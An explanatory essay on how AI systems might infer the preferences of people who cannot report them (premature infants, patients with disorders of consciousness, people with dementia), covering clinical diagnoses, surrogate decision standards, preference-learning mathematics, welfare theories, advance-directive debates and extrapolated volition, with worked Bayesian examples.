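# Inferring the preferences of people who cannot communicate them

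## Who cannot report their preferences, and why this is hard for an AI system

Many people cannot tell anyone what they want. Infants have not yet learned to speak, some people with profound intellectual disability never will, and brain injury or dementia can take language away from people who have used it for decades. Others must decide how to feed, treat and house them, and deciding well requires some idea of what they like, want or would wish on reflection. Such a preference is welfare-relevant when satisfying it plausibly makes the person's own life go better (philosophers disagree about what does). Relatives, nurses and doctors have always estimated these preferences from what they observe and remember. AI systems could now help them, but the usual methods for teaching these systems what people prefer require the person to respond in some way.

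Three imagined patients show what evidence the people around them have of their preferences. A newborn, delivered fourteen weeks early, is in intensive care with a breathing tube. She grimaces when a nurse pricks her heel for blood, and her parents and doctors must decide how much pain relief to give her and how long to continue treatment. A man of 35 has opened his eyes five weeks after a motorcycle crash but does not respond to anything people say to him, and the doctors ask his wife whether he would want them to continue treatment. A woman of 84 with advanced dementia no longer speaks in sentences. She turns her head away from the spoon at lunch and hums when a carer plays dance music. Twelve years ago she told her daughter that she never wanted doctors to prolong her life in such a state.

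### The evidence each person leaves

Newborns and many people with profound intellectual disability have never had language. They have left no remark, letter or signed form, so an estimate of their preferences has to rest on their present behaviour, on bodily signs such as heart rate, and on what is true of others like them. A newborn has only a few days of history, while a man of forty with a profound disability has decades, and his mother may know that one particular sound means he has had enough.

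People who have lost language, like the woman with dementia, leave a long record of what they said, bought, refused and believed. Her record is detailed but old, and she made it before she knew what her present life would be like. Her current behavior is also evidence, and her humming may suggest a different preference from the one she told her daughter.

Some people can think but cannot move. They may have definite opinions about their current care but no way to express them. If someone finds a way for them to communicate, even by blinking, they can say what they prefer, which nobody in the other groups can do.

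Nobody at the bedside can tell which group the man from the motorcycle crash belongs to. Like the woman, he has a past record, but he may have lost all understanding or may be following every word.

### The clinical names

Doctors describe states like his by two features, arousal (being awake) and awareness. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026), a paper on palliative care after brain injury, and *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier, 2025) define these states in largely the same way. A patient in a coma shows neither arousal nor awareness, and their eyes stay shut. A patient in unresponsive wakefulness, formerly called "the vegetative state", opens their eyes and sleeps and wakes in cycles but shows no awareness of their surroundings. A patient in a minimally conscious state shows some evidence of awareness, which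 comes and goes and may be no more than following a moving object with their eyes. A patient with cognitive motor dissociation shows no response to commands at the bedside, but measurements of their brain activity show that they are following them. A patient with locked-in syndrome is awake, aware and able to think but almost completely paralysed, and usually communicates by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

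Aubinet and colleagues point out that locked-in syndrome is not a disorder of consciousness. Cognitive motor dissociation is a finding made in addition to one of the other diagnoses. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, counted a patient as having it when a standard bedside examination found neither command-following nor intelligible speech, but a brain scan or a recording of the brain's electrical activity showed a response to an instruction such as "imagine playing tennis". About a quarter of the patients who did not follow commands at the bedside met that definition. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, note that the literature contains 25 labels for the phenomenon, and the experts they polled preferred "covert awareness".

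These diagnoses are themselves inferences from behaviour, and they can be wrong. The bedside scales rely on spoken instructions, so a patient who has lost the use of language can look less conscious than he is. Aubinet and colleagues cite a study in which half of a group of fully conscious patients with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, scored as minimally conscious. Doctors can also overestimate a patient's consciousness. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome*, a case series from 2025, follows two men with end-stage motor neurone disease who had communicated with their eyes until the eye movements failed. Their doctors first supposed that both men were still thinking but totally paralysed, but the series argues that they had a disorder of consciousness.

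### Two standards for deciding

When a patient cannot communicate reliably, the decision usually passes to a surrogate, most often a relative, who decides or advises on the patient's behalf. According to Hawkins, surrogates are supposed to report what the patient said about the matter or, if the patient never spoke of it, apply the patient's values to the decision. This standard, called substituted judgment, means deciding as the patient would have decided if able to. The other standard, best interests, means deciding by what would be best for the patient overall, with the patient's known wishes as one part of that.

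An AI system's estimate plays a different role under each standard. Under substituted judgment, it predicts what the person would decide, and a correct prediction largely determines what should be done. Under best interests, it is one consideration alongside pain, prognosis and anything else that affects the person's good. For the woman with dementia, substituted judgment gives most of the weight to her remark to her daughter, while best interests allows the humming to count for more. Substituted judgment cannot be applied to the newborn because she has never held a value that anyone could apply, and a model's prediction of what she "would have chosen" would describe other people's values.

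### How AI systems usually learn preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the field's habits, describes the usual aim for a system that serves one person as satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible. The system needs those preferences in a form it can compute with, normally a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person favours it. Engineers set these numbers using stated answers, ratings, comparisons or observed choices.

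Asking is the most direct method, but it also demands the most of the person, who has to understand the question, know their own mind and put it into words. Even fluent adults find this hard. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, reports that people struggle to express their values outside concrete examples. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI assistants with how they then rated the responses. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the qualities it had asked about. Chen studied chat assistants, so applying the finding to medical wishes is an extrapolation. But "I never want to live like that" is also an abstract priority, and it may be less useful than a grieving family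 hopes for deciding about spoon-feeding or antibiotics.

Ratings and comparisons are less demanding than describing preferences in words. In a comparison, the person sees two outputs and indicates the better one, which is easier than giving either an absolute score, according to *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025). Developers train language models on large numbers of such judgments. But the person must still perceive both options, remember them long enough to compare them, and give a signal that someone else can read.

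Inferring preferences from observed choices seems to require the least of a person, because nobody has to ask them anything. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's actions and infers a reward function that would explain them. Recommender systems do something similar with clicks and purchases. But the person must still be able to act, and must have real alternatives and enough control over events for the action to express a preference.

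The mathematics makes these requirements plain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) brings comparisons, demonstrations and physical corrections of a robot under a single scheme, in which every piece of behaviour is a choice from a set of options. For a choice between A and B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B)))

where r is the reward function and β measures how closely the person's choices follow it. Suppose that r(A) exceeds r(B) by 1. With β at 2 the person picks A about 88% of the time, and a few choices are enough to reveal the preference. With β at 0.1 the figure is 52%, and the observer would need many hundreds of choices to tell it from a coin toss. Somebody exhausted, confused or in pain may well be nearer the second case.

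The man from the crash is a harder case because, if he cannot move, lying still was his only option. The general form of the equation then gives that option a probability of 1 for any r, so a system could learn nothing about what he wants from a year of video. The newborn's grimace may present the same problem, since a reflex is not a choice among alternatives. The woman who turns from the spoon probably is choosing, but the scheme also needs a grounding, a rule that ties each option to the course of events it stands for. She may be refusing the soup, lunch, the pain of swallowing with a sore mouth, or being fed by a stranger. A system that picks the wrong grounding will infer a wrong preference and assign it high confidence.

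Choices are a poor guide to welfare even when people choose freely. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences inferred from behaviour may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those that have narrowed to match the available options, and people who have spent years in an institution with a fixed menu and bedtime may well have them.

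### Does alignment need language?

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, meaning alignment that holds up in complex settings between parties with complex aims. He does not claim that it is sufficient. If he is right, the project of inferring the preferences of people who cannot communicate them looks doubtful.

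LaCroix's main argument starts from the principal-agent problem in economics, which can arise whenever one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). He argues that the problem is fundamentally a shortage of information rather than a conflict of interests, because a principal who knew everything relevant could write a contract that controlled even a selfish agent, while two parties who want the same thing can still fail. In his example, the principal picks a number and the agent must guess it for both to win a prize. They share the same goal, but the agent can still guess wrong. If aligning an AI system with a person has the same structure, it requires a way to pass information, and more complicated matters require a richer one. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, an earlier draft, explains that the hard cases require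 language because it is compositional, so a limited stock of words and rules yields an unlimited number of distinct messages.

He also sees problems with having a system learn values by watching people. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the method falsely assumes that people act optimally. Watching is also slower than asking, and in high-stakes cases there may be no time for it.

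Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's later book, doubts that the economic analogy is a deep one. In the standard principal-agent problem, the agent knows more than the principal about its own conduct, whereas an AI system may have no such knowledge of itself. The analogy also fits poorly when patients cannot speak, because the hidden information is the principal's and a newborn cannot draw up a contract, however much anyone knows. The number game still applies despite both objections, because a nurse may want exactly the same thing as a silent patient and still have to guess the number.

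Parents and nurses manage partly without language, which is an obvious reply to LaCroix. A father offers milk, then a dry nappy, then his shoulder, until the crying stops. LaCroix leaves room for this, since he accepts that simple signals can align simple values. The father's method works because each attempt takes little effort and the baby responds within minutes, although a baby who falls quiet may be worn out rather than content. He cannot learn this way whether his daughter would accept an operation now for better lungs at twenty. The reply therefore holds for comfort, hunger and company but not for considered wishes, which is roughly the limit LaCroix would expect.

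It is also a better defence of the father than of a machine. LaCroix draws on work suggesting that parties who share a great deal of common ground can coordinate with less language. The father has been cold and hungry himself, whereas an AI system has only what people have written about cold and hunger and what its sensors measure. But the system may be able to get the words it needs from other people, or from what the patient said in the past. The wife can talk, the nurse can say what usually follows a certain grimace, and the woman with dementia talked for eighty years. LaCroix's argument concerns two parties communicating, and it leaves open how far a third person's words, or the patient's own earlier words, can make up for what the patient cannot say now.

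### The order of the work

Anyone who tries to fill that gap must first choose which preferences to estimate, because the woman's liking for dance music and her old wish about treatment require different evidence. They must then state the assumptions that link a sign to a preference, since no amount of data can supply them. Clinicians should then test whether the person can answer after all, because one reliable yes or no from the man in the hospital bed could make much of the indirect inference unnecessary.

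If the person does not answer, the estimator turns to behaviour and bodily signals, which must be handled differently in infants than in adults with profound disability or advanced dementia. Other evidence comes from relatives, people in similar circumstances, and the person's own earlier words and habits. Before anyone relies on the result in a decision about treatment or care, the estimator combines these sources and tests the combined method on people whose real preferences can be checked.

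## Choosing which preferences to estimate

The question "What does she prefer?" can mean at least five things, and evidence about one may have no bearing on another. A nurse who watches the woman with dementia eat lunch learns a lot about whether she enjoys soup, but almost nothing about what she would have thought, at 72, of being fed by hand. Estimators who do not choose in advance which preference to estimate will probably estimate whatever their data happen to measure, which for an AI system at a bedside is whatever the cameras and monitors record.

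### Five possible targets

Present likes and dislikes concern how an experience feels to the person while it lasts. Anyone who can feel good or bad can have them. The newborn can dislike the needle, and the woman can like the dance music. The man from the crash may like and dislike many things or nothing, depending on whether he is aware.

A present want is directed at something the person is moved to get, keep or avoid. The woman wants the spoon to go away. The newborn may want milk or warmth in a minimal sense, but she has no view on dialysis because she has no idea what it is. If the man is following the talk around his bed, he may want specific things, such as for somebody to turn off the television.

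Only people who once had capacity can have held wishes before losing it, which rules out the newborn. Even people who had capacity may not have formed a wish about the matter. The woman had formed one and told her daughter, but the man was 35 and healthy and may never have thought about it.

The wishes a person would form if they were informed and able are hypothetical, so the person may not hold them now or have held them before. Substituted judgment aims at something like these wishes when the patient never discussed the decision.

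Finally, some interests don't correspond to any preference. A newborn has an interest in growing up with healthy lungs, although she has no attitude towards lungs. A doctor can weigh that interest without claiming that the newborn wants healthy lungs.

### Wanting and liking

Liking is the pleasure of having something, while wanting is the motivation to get it. People usually want what they like, so evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. But a smoker can crave a cigarette and get little enjoyment from it, and a person can enjoy a song they would never have asked to hear.

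Suppose the woman with dementia tries the front door handle every afternoon. She wants to go out. But if she is cold and frightened each time her daughter takes her into the garden, she does not like being outside, and carers who considered only her attempts to open the door would keep upsetting her. Reaching, pulling and turning away are mainly evidence of what she wants, while her face, voice and muscle tension once she is outside are better evidence of what she likes.

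Any system that learns from choices infers a reward function that describes what moves a person to act. Treating that function as a measure of enjoyment requires a further assumption. The newborn can pursue very little, so most of the evidence about her concerns what she likes rather than what she wants.

### What theories of welfare select

Philosophers disagree about which of these targets matters in itself. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so they would estimate likes and dislikes. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied, with stronger desires counting for more, so they would estimate wants. Some of them would count only the wants that an informed person would have. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether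 or not they want them, so they would focus on interests.

When the woman turns away from the spoon, a hedonist asks whether eating is unpleasant for her. A desire theorist asks whether she wants to be left alone, and an objective-list theorist asks whether the food and the company are good for her even if she doesn't enjoy or want them.

Infants are a hard test for these theories because their minds are so simple. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, the philosopher Eden Lin bases an argument about everyone's welfare on this. Lin calls a theory "simple" if a subject needs only basic capacities to do well by its standard, and "sophisticated" if the subject needs more. Hedonism and a plain desire theory are simple, since they require only the capacity for pleasure and the capacity to desire, respectively. On one sophisticated theory, something is good for you only if you value it, which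 includes believing that it is good. Newborns have no such beliefs, so if this theory were true of them, no newborn could be doing well, which Lin considers plainly false.

Defenders of sophisticated theories can reply that these theories apply only to people with the necessary capacities. Lin answers with an imaginary child, Baby, who has a great deal of pleasure and very little pain, in amounts that stay the same as he grows up. One day Baby gains the capacity to value things but does not use it for a while. If a sophisticated theory now applies to him, his welfare has fallen from very high to zero at best, although his experience is as pleasant as it was the day before. Lin finds it implausible that gaining an unused capacity could have this effect, and concludes that sophisticated theories are false of adults too.

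A draft reply, *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, accepts the kind of switch that Lin finds implausible. It holds that a person's welfare depends on their judgements about what is good or bad for them, or on their desires if they are incapable of such judgements. The two sides hardly differ over the newborn, since both count only her simple attitudes. They differ more over dementia, in which a person loses the capacities that Baby gains. If the draft is right, the woman's judgements about her life must at some stage stop determining her welfare and her desires take over, and somebody would have to work out whether she has reached that stage.

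A plain desire theory passes Lin's test, because a newborn can have desires. But *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children* (Skelton 2015) argues that the theory misses some of what matters to a child. The argument uses Robert Nozick's thought experiment of an "experience machine", which gives its users any experiences they like while they live in an illusion. Many adults would refuse to plug in because they want contact with reality. A small child may not have that desire, in which case the theory gives no reason to keep her out. Yet most people think the machine would be worse for her than real friends and real play. Her desires are too few to cover everything that is good for her, even if there is nothing wrong with the ones she has. Skelton is writing about toddlers, but the point should apply even more strongly to newborns.

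The machine is also a problem for hedonism, because it supplies as much pleasure as anyone could want. Skelton adds a more ordinary case, a child who could spend the afternoon playing with friends or passively watching television and would be equally happy either way. Most people still think playing is better for her, even if neither choice affects her later happiness. Hedonists can answer that adults' intuitions about such cases come from habit and culture. Skelton replies that hedonists also rely on intuition when they argue that pleasure is good, so they cannot dismiss intuitions only when they conflict with hedonism.

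Philosophers have mostly written objective lists for adults, with entries such as long-term projects and reflective life plans that small children cannot have. The lists also allow that a child could do well without feeling any happiness, which Skelton rejects. His hybrid view is that a young child fares well when she is happy in things worthy of happiness, such as intellectual activity, loving relationships and play. He leaves open whether infants need a simpler account, because he thinks happiness is partly a judgement about how one's life feels.

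Judging the newborn's heel prick mostly doesn't depend on which theory of welfare is right. Her pain is bad according to hedonism, any sensible objective list, and a desire theory if she wants it to stop. The choice of theory matters more when deciding whether to continue her treatment. A hedonist needs a forecast of pleasure and pain over her whole life, a desire theorist has almost no present desires to work with, and an objective-list theorist needs to know which relationships and activities will be open to her. Designers who build a system that gives a single figure for her welfare have chosen among these theories, even if they didn't realize it.

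### Dworkin, Dresser and Margo

A person with dementia may have too many preferences, some of which conflict. The best-known example is Margo, whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin introduced into the debate in 1993. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) describes her as a woman with advanced dementia who spends hours happily looking at the same magazines and eats heartily. Years earlier she had made clear that, if she ever developed advanced dementia, she did not want her life extended in any way. If she catches pneumonia that antibiotics would easily cure, should doctors give them to her?

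Dworkin thought that they should follow the directive, the record of her earlier wishes. Jennifer Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, reconstructs the part of his argument that concerns the welfare of such patients. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which rest on a person's judgements about what makes a life good. He assumes that the patient now has only experiential interests of her own. But he thinks her old critical interest in avoiding a demented old age still counts, and that critical interests matter more. He also holds that satisfying a desire can be good for someone who never feels the satisfaction. On this view, dying of the pneumonia would be better for her.

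The other part concerns autonomy, her right to run her own life. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, written before he discussed Margo, Dworkin (1986) argues that the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own character and convictions, even when their choices seem bad for them. The last years are part of that life, so a competent person's decisions about them keep their authority after she loses capacity. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. He rejects the view that choices deserve respect because people generally know their own interests best, since autonomy also protects choices that people know to be against their interests, as when a patient gives up treatment so that somebody else can have it. That view would also give little support to old directives, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never encountered.

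Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If he is competent when he pleads for blood, his plea counts as a change of mind and doctors should respect it. If an accident has left him deranged, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, because he lacks the capacity to revoke his earlier decision. The same reasoning applies to a patient with dementia who earlier refused treatment and now begs to live. Dworkin admits that the consequences are austere, and he allows that others may have good reasons to treat her anyway, though doing so would override her autonomy.

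The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser opposed him in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), arguing that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) gives some of the psychological reasons for doubting such directives. People often overestimate how much illness or injury would harm their well-being, and many of those who become disabled adjust better than others expect. A patient may also have forgotten the values behind her directive, while her words and behaviour now express different preferences.

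The best reply on Dworkin's side is that a directive need not rest on a prediction of how the patient will feel. Hawkins describes an imaginary patient, Rupina, who knew that people with dementia can be content but refused treatment anyway, because she disliked the thought of her life ending in dementia. She made no prediction about how it would feel, so her present happiness does not show that she was mistaken.

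The best reply on Dresser's side may be one Hawkins makes, that even a careful, autonomous wish can be bad for the person who holds it. People sometimes achieve what they value and find that, by their own standards, they are no better off. Whether someone has the right to make a choice is therefore a separate question from whether the choice is good for them. Rupina enjoys her life and fears dying, and Hawkins concludes that antibiotics would be best for her, but takes no position on whether respect for the directive should nevertheless prevail.

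Others dispute Dworkin's picture of the patient. Jaworska argues in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which would give them critical interests now as well as in the past. Franklin-Hall holds in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (2024) that others should ordinarily treat a person's current values as authoritative, though he resists the view that past attitudes can never affect what is good for someone now.

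More data on Margo's mood would not settle the dispute, because Dworkin and Dresser can agree that she is content. In a real case, it would help to know why the person made the request. If the woman of 84 made hers because she expected to be miserable, her humming is evidence that she was wrong. If she thought advanced dementia was an undignified way to end a life, the humming is not evidence against her reason. Her daughter may remember the reason, and an interviewer or an AI system collecting evidence should ask her.

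For Dworkin, precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision, made with the patient's present circumstances in mind. He denies that others can construct one from her habits and general outlook, however well it would fit them. A model's prediction of what the man from the crash would have chosen may therefore be useful evidence about his interests, but on Dworkin's view even a very accurate prediction lacks the authority of a directive.

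### What the person would want if they knew more

Predictions of that kind aim at idealised preferences, the ones a person would have under better conditions for choosing. People estimate these easily in everyday life. In an example from Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, but there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. Arbital calls this extrapolating the friend's volition, and lists three main ways of doing it: supposing that the person knew more facts, had considered more arguments, or understood and controlled themselves better.

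Philosophers worked on similar ideas earlier. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want. Railton's definition includes the actual self because the two selves can have different needs. A fully informed version of the man from the crash would not need a physiotherapist who explains things slowly, but he might well want one for his actual self.

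Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to a whole population. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI system should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and that it should act on those wishes where they converge. "Coherent" refers to this agreement between people, so only the extrapolation matters when deciding for one patient who cannot communicate.

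In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Adrià Moret extends the proposal to beings who cannot reason about their values. He argues that the system should extrapolate the volitions of all present and future sentient beings. He fears that if it extrapolated only human volitions, animals and conscious computer programs would count only as far as humans cared about them, and might suffer on an enormous scale. He mentions children and people with severe cognitive disabilities only in passing, as people whom Yudkowsky would already include.

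Moret's argument about animals also bears on people who cannot communicate their preferences. He says every sentient being has goals in a broad sense, because it wants good experiences and wants to be free of bad ones. The system he describes would build a detailed model of the being's mind, add knowledge and reasoning ability to the model, and infer the resulting preferences, leaving the being itself unchanged. A squirrel need not be able to reflect on its values, because the system adds the missing abilities to the model, as it would for humans, who cannot work out their own extrapolated volitions either. Moret concedes that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like. He also doubts whether anyone should attempt the scheme in practice, partly because errors in carrying it out could cause great suffering.

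The comparison between squirrels and adult humans omits a difference in what the model starts with. An adult already has values, which new information can correct or extend, while a small child's values are still forming. Skelton objects to Brandt's theory on this ground. He thinks Railton's theory has a further problem, because informing a child well enough to judge her own good would turn her into an adult and remove the child's perspective that the exercise was meant to respect. The informed adviser might also favour the adult she will become over the child she is now.

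### An infant's many adult selves

Even if extrapolation could turn a newborn into an informed adult, it would have to choose which one. For an adult patient, the extrapolated wish W can be written roughly as

W = E(v, k)

where v stands for the values they already have, k for the knowledge and reasoning ability that the model adds, and E for the process of extrapolation. A newborn's v is almost empty. To get an adult's answer, the model must also supply an upbringing u, with a language, a family, friends and perhaps a religion:

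W = E(v, k, u)

What a newborn would grow up to want depends on how she is raised, and nothing about her at birth determines which upbringing to assume. Suppose she may need a blood transfusion. She might grow up to refuse blood on principle if raised as a Jehovah's Witness, but think that refusal absurd if raised outside the faith. The question "What would she want?" then has no single answer, so a better model could not find one.

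One way around the problem is to count only what nearly all her possible adult selves would want. They would presumably agree that doctors should treat her pain and protect her lungs, so the method can guide many decisions. But it would produce the same recommendations for almost any baby with her condition, so it is a way of working out infants' interests, and calling the result her preferences adds nothing.

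Another option is to assume the upbringing she is most likely to have, in her own family. This would give a more definite answer, but much of it would come from her parents' values. Parents may have a good claim to decide for their child. If so, they should decide openly, without using a model to present their values as hers.

Neither method works well for deciding whether to continue her treatment. She has an adult self only if she survives, so a model could consult only future selves for whom the treatment worked. Their gratitude would be evidence about what survival can be like, but it would leave out the futures in which she suffered for weeks in intensive care and died.

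Adults who have always had a profound intellectual disability raise a similar problem. A man of forty may have firm likes and dislikes, but a model that gave him language and abstract reasoning would have to invent the life in which he acquired them. For the woman with dementia, the result depends on the model's starting point. If the model restores her memory and reasoning, it will probably recover something like her outlook at 72, including her old wish. If it keeps her present concerns and adds only information about the available treatments, it may find that she wants to stay alive for the music. A programmer who chooses between these starting points is therefore largely choosing between Dworkin's view and Dresser's.

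It is therefore safer to estimate the targets separately and keep the results separate, so that decision-makers can see where they conflict. Likes and dislikes will often be enough for choosing music or pain relief, but decisions about prolonging life usually need more. For someone who once had capacity, that includes their past wishes, regardless of how settled those were or what legal force they carry. For a newborn, it means her interests, described as interests rather than preferences.

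| Target | Who can have it | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present likes and dislikes | The newborn and the woman with dementia; the man from the crash if he is aware | Facial expression, sounds, muscle tension and bodily signs during an experience |
| Present wants | The woman; the newborn in a rudimentary form; the man if he is aware | Reaching, pushing or turning away; choices between real alternatives; the man's own answers if he can give any |
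| Wishes held before capacity was lost | The woman; the man if he ever formed one; never the newborn | Written directives, remembered remarks and the reasons given for them |
| Wishes the person would form if informed and able | The man; the woman, though the answer depends on the starting point; the newborn only where her possible adult selves agree | Known values and past decisions, facts about the condition and treatment, choices of similar people |
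| Interests that correspond to no preference | All three | Prognosis, the effects of each option, and an openly stated view of what makes a life go well |

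## Stating the assumptions that link signs to preferences

After choosing a target, an interpreter still needs assumptions to get from a sign to a preference. Suppose a shopper, Ben, takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) uses this example in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* to show that many different values fit the same behaviour. Someone who knows that Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake, but they did not learn of his dislike by watching him take the can. Anyone who interprets a cry or a turned head also relies on background assumptions that the observation does not contain. Writing these assumptions down lets other people check them.

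### Inverse planning

If you know what a person wants and how they act, you can predict what they will do. Inverse planning runs the prediction backwards, from what they did to what they probably wanted, using Bayes' rule:

P(preference | behaviour, model) ∝ P(behaviour | preference, model) × P(preference)

The left-hand side is the probability that the person has a certain preference, given their behaviour. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how often somebody with that preference would behave this way. The second, the prior, is how probable the preference was before anyone saw the behaviour. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the estimator multiplies the two terms for each candidate preference and scales the results to add up to 100%. The model of how the person acts covers what they believe, which movements they can make, and how often they do something that doesn't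 serve their goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics for inferring preferences from people's choices over time. In both fields, each method needs a further rule for choosing among the many reward functions that fit. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that giving up on a story had a value of zero, rather than inferring it from the data, and measured everything else against it.

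### An infant turns away from a spoon

An eight-month-old has eaten half a bowl of mashed carrot and turns her head away from the next spoonful. She may be full, dislike the carrot, or want to sleep. She may also want more carrot, if her head turned by reflex when the spoon touched her face. The numbers that follow are invented to show the arithmetic. Each of the four possibilities has a prior of 25%.

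Suppose first that her head turns are nearly always choices. She turns away from 80% of spoonfuls if she is full, 60% if she dislikes the carrot, 50% if she is tired and 10% if she wants more. These likelihoods add up to 200%, so with equal priors, the probability that she is full when she turns away is 80/200, or 40%.

If a reflex also turns her head on 60% of offers, whatever she wants, the likelihoods rise to 92%, 84%, 80% and 64%, and the four possibilities become hard to tell apart. If she has no such reflex but has not yet learned to stop eating when full, so that a full stomach makes her turn away only 20% of the time, dislike becomes the best explanation.

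| Model of how she acts | Full | Dislikes carrot | Tired | Wants more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turns are nearly always choices | 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| A reflex often turns her head | 29% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| She does not yet stop when full | 14% | 43% | 36% | 7% |

A father who accepts the top row would probably end the meal, and one who accepts the bottom row would try a different food. If he accepts the reflex model, he has learned almost nothing and should offer the spoon again without touching her face. His conclusion also depends on the prior. If she drank a bottle half an hour ago, he might start with 55% for fullness and 15% for each of the other explanations, and the 40% in the top row would rise to 71%.

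He can also collect better evidence, such as by offering banana. Suppose a baby who turns her head by choice accepts banana 10% of the time if she is full, 80% if she only dislikes carrot, 30% if she is tired and 90% if she wanted more carrot. If she eats the banana, the probability that she dislikes carrot rises from 30% to 60%. If she has not learned to stop when full, she might accept banana 80% of the time even when full, and the probability of dislike is then 55%. The two models led to different conclusions about the head turn, but after the banana test their estimates differ by only five percentage points.

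### Why more data cannot supply the model

The banana helped because the father was comparing a few models he had already spelled out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such a list, no amount of observation would settle both the model and the preference.

Their set-up is generous to the observer, who already knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and also knows how the world responds to each action. Further watching would add nothing. The observer's task is to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if

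p(R) = π

For any reward function R, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can ignore R and output π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an AI system does to help on this basis, there is a possible reward function under which it loses at least half as much value as the worst possible policy could lose.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann build three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour perfectly. The first combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything, so the baby at the spoon wants nothing and merely moves. The second gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else, with a planner that always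 takes the largest immediate reward. Under this pair, she wanted to turn her head at exactly that moment, and she has never made a mistake. The third flips the signs of both the planner and the reward in the second, so she hates everything she does and her planner always picks the worst option.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Applying a planner to a reward function yields π in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Each degenerate pair is π with a few instructions added, so its complexity is close to the minimum. A sensible account of a person is more complex because it has to include how far, and where, they depart from good sense. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for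 chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to contain thousands of facts like that, so a preference for simplicity makes it less likely to be chosen.

Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a preference from its opposite. Reversing both the correct planner and the correct reward function describes a person who wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in exactly the wrong way, so her predicted behaviour is unchanged. The reversal adds only a couple of instructions. The explanation that a baby wants to go hungry but eats because she pursues that goal in the wrong way is therefore about as simple as the explanation that she wants to eat.

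In physics this sort of tie would be harmless because, as Armstrong points out in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful for making them. But a carer needs more than predictions, because the two babies need opposite treatment.

Armstrong and Mindermann's claims about simplicity hold only for what they call reasonable programming languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complex than degenerate ones, citing the intricacy of human bias and the long failure to find a simple formula for rationality. The problem of reversed preferences does not depend on that conjecture.

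### What the result leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions to infer preferences, such as assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They don't conclude that inference is impossible, and they leave open how few assumptions would be enough.

Even two modest assumptions exclude many reward functions. Suppose that a needle is bad for a baby and that milk is good for her when she is hungry. A reward of zero for everything contradicts both assumptions. Rewards of only 1 and 0 cannot make the needle bad, and rewards of only −1 and 0 cannot make the milk good. The reverse of a correct reward function is also excluded, because it would make the needle good. A degenerate pair could still satisfy both assumptions and have no content beyond them, so a useful set of assumptions has to cover more of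 her life.

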